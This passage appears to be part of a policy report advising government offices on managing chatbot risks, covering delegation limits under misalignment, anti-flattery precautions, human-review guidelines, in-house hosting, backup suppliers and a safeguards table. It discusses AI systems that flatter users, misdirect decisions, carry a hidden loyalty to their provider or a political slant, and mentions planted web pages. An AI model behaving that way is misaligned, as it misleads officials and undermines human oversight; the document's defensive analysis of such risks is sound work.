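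Few officials would put the chance that their chatbot is trying to harm them anywhere near a third, so sharing information is usually the better choice under the model. Limits make more sense when a loss matters much more than an equal gain, as in a criminal investigation or a law that would be hard to repeal. If the energy ministry knows from field trials that 30 per cent of homes would benefit from a heat pump grant, for example, it could let the system select at most 10 per cent of all homes. A hostile system could then misdirect grants to no more than 10 per cent of homes, but an honest one could find only a third of those that would benefit.

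The model in *Friend or Foe* is less suited to milder problems, such as a chatbot that flatters its users, because it considers only a single decision and an AI that is either completely aligned or completely misaligned. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) allows for an AI whose values differ only somewhat from the user's. It concludes that delegating every kind of decision requires nearly perfect alignment, but that delegating particular kinds can be worthwhile even with moderate misalignment, if the AI is sufficiently more accurate than the person or can do things the person can't. A ministry could therefore use a system freely to compare technical standards, but not at all for advice on regulating the system's provider.

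Withholding the user's identity and preferred conclusion is an easy precaution against flattery. For example, an aide can ask about the heat pump scheme without mentioning that the minister launched it. But some advice depends on such details, and nobody can advise on coalition talks without knowing the parties. The system may also use the account's history or an uploaded file to infer what the aide left out.

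### Writing down one's own view first

The order in which people see evidence affects how much a system influences them. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of user reviews influenced people most when they saw the summary before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion. An official can use this by reading a few of the original documents and noting a provisional view before opening the chatbot.

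As a precaution, people can write down their own view before seeing the AI's advice, but this can also make them ignore good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence in that first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42 per cent, whether or not the AI was right. Only 27 people took part, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Still, someone who has written a view down may become more attached to it, so it helps to label the note provisional and record what evidence would change the view.

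Challenging advice has a similar drawback. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those. Overriding it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Doubt about an answer is a good reason to check it before deciding whether to reverse it.

### What "human in the loop" should require

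Governments often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews what an AI system produces. AlgorithmWatch complains that government rules rarely specify what this person must do. The British government's AI Playbook requires "meaningful human control at the right stages" and tells officials to review outputs, but assumes that they can identify what the AI contributed. Germany's federal guidelines require human oversight and let each authority decide which steps it can give to AI. An official can comply with such rules by skimming a memo and approving it.

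To fill this gap, AlgorithmWatch published Helming and Marsh's guidelines, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, on 5 August 2026. The guidelines set out seven steps for any use of a chatbot that might affect an office's goals, options or reasons. Copying figures into a table doesn't normally require these steps, though someone should still check them.

The office first decides whether this procedure applies to its use of the chatbot. If it does, the office names one person to be responsible for what it accepts from the chatbot and another to check what is accepted, and makes sure both know the risks. The responsible person challenges the chatbot's answers and keeps a short record, which the checker reviews. From time to time, the whole team looks through a sample of records for recurring problems.

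The record has to show what the chatbot contributed, what the office accepted or doubted, and what other framings of the problem the office considered. It doesn't need a fixed format, but saving the prompts and drafts makes it much easier for the checker to see what changed. If the record doesn't show that anyone challenged the chatbot's advice, the checker sends the work back.

Helming and Marsh illustrate this with an invented official, Alex, who is writing a brief on traffic congestion. Before using a chatbot, Alex lists the groups affected and the main trade-offs, and sends the list to a manager, Morgan. The chatbot first recommends charging drivers. When Alex asks how to limit costs for low-income commuters, it recommends more public transport instead. Alex repeats the question for each group on the list, asks for criticisms of the leading options, and marks everything added since starting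 to use the chatbot. Morgan thinks the chatbot had too much influence on the shortlist, and plans to ask outside experts for their own proposals before showing them Alex's.

Morgan's plan is probably the most valuable part of the example, because it brings in people whose ideas the chatbot has not yet shaped. Under the guidelines, offices should also treat similar answers from colleagues who used chatbots as "shared influence", not consensus. That advice follows directly from the evidence on shared errors.

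If the steps add an hour to each of 200 memos a quarter, an office of 20 staff spends 25 working days on them each quarter, or about 2 per cent of its time. The guidelines don't include a trial, so nobody knows how many skewed answers the steps would catch. AlgorithmWatch itself asks whether documentation changes behaviour or just creates paperwork. Staff in a hurry could leave the list they were meant to write first until afterwards, or use a chatbot on their own phones and record nothing. A checker who knows nothing about transport may approve a well-documented mistake.

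### Hosting a model in-house

If an office runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no outside supplier can shut the model off or update it silently, so the office's test results stay valid until it changes something itself. The office also writes the system prompt and can have specialists inspect the model's internal workings in a white-box audit. Gorbett and colleagues found that reading models' internal activity as well as their answers reduced the share of false claims accepted by both models in a pair from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent. The improvement came entirely from greater accuracy, because the two models' errors were no more independent than before.

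Hosting a model in-house does not remove a slant or loyalty already in its weights. A frozen model also becomes outdated, and connecting it to web search brings back the risk of planted pages. The office has to pay for computers and specialists, and must guard against its own staff or contractors tampering with the model or the system prompt.

A tool that a government calls its own may still depend on outside providers. AlgorithmWatch reports that Switzerland's GovGPT is built on Meta's openly available Llama model, whereas Britain's Redbox was software layered around models from outside companies, including OpenAI. A tool like Redbox can give a government control over its documents and settings, but the outside company can still change or withdraw the model.

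### Keeping a second supplier under contract

A second contract gives an office another system to use if its main supplier fails, raises its price or makes its model worse. It also weakens the main supplier's bargaining position. In the earlier example, leaving the supplier would cost a ministry 8 million, so the supplier could add 3 million to its price. If the ministry has already tested a second system and trained staff to use it, leaving might cost only 3 million. With the same equal split of gains, the supplier could then add only 0.5 million. The second contract would save money if it cost less than 2.5 million, even before counting any policy favours the ministry no longer feels pressed to grant.

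These benefits depend on using the second system regularly. A ministry could do a tenth of its work on it and occasionally switch everything over for a day, as it would to test a backup generator. It should also check what the two suppliers have in common, since both may answer to the same government or rent computers from the same company. The Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the US export-control order of June 2026 followed a warning from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider.

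Shared technical standards can also limit the choice. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) describes how Google redesigned the part of its Chrome browser that ad blockers rely on. Google gave security and speed as its reasons and didn't ban any ad blockers, but the change made them less capable. Firefox kept the older design, so people who wanted full blocking could still get it by switching browsers.

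Gamba and colleagues see a similar risk in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Companies that sell AI platforms make up the board that governs it, where user organisations have no formal place. Two suppliers might therefore impose the same restriction at once. The comparison rests on four earlier technologies and cannot predict what will happen to AI agents, but it is a good reason to keep archives and prompts in formats that work without any particular supplier.

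### Matching safeguards to failures

The right amount of protection depends on the stakes. A citizen deciding how to vote can reasonably stop after checking one official page and asking one other system. A legislator's office can divide the checking among its staff. A head of government is the most attractive target for people who want to steer decisions, and has the resources for protections that would be excessive for anyone else.

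| Failure | Citizen | Legislator's office | Head of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Check any decisive fact on an official page | Have someone check decisive claims against the originals | Ask specialists who have not seen the AI's answer |
| Answers that suit the user | Ask without revealing a preference | Repeat the question with the opposite preference | Have staff ask without naming the leader or the preferred policy |
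| Political slant | Read the strongest case from each side | Compare two systems with different leanings, then ask outside experts | Have advisers who disagree write their views before using AI |
| Commercial influence | Ask for a comparison table based on one's own criteria | Remove suppliers' names before a system compares bids | Keep AI suppliers out of advice on their own contracts |
| Hidden loyalty | Ask a rival's system about anything that affects the provider | Do the same, and have a person write a separate assessment | Commission a white-box audit, and take the most sensitive decisions without AI |
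| Silent change or shut-off | Keep copies of important work | Keep a second supplier and practise switching | Host a model in-house, with a second supplier that another government cannot cut off at the same time |
| Skill loss | Try the problem before asking | Hold regular unaided exercises | Keep a team that can brief the leader without AI |
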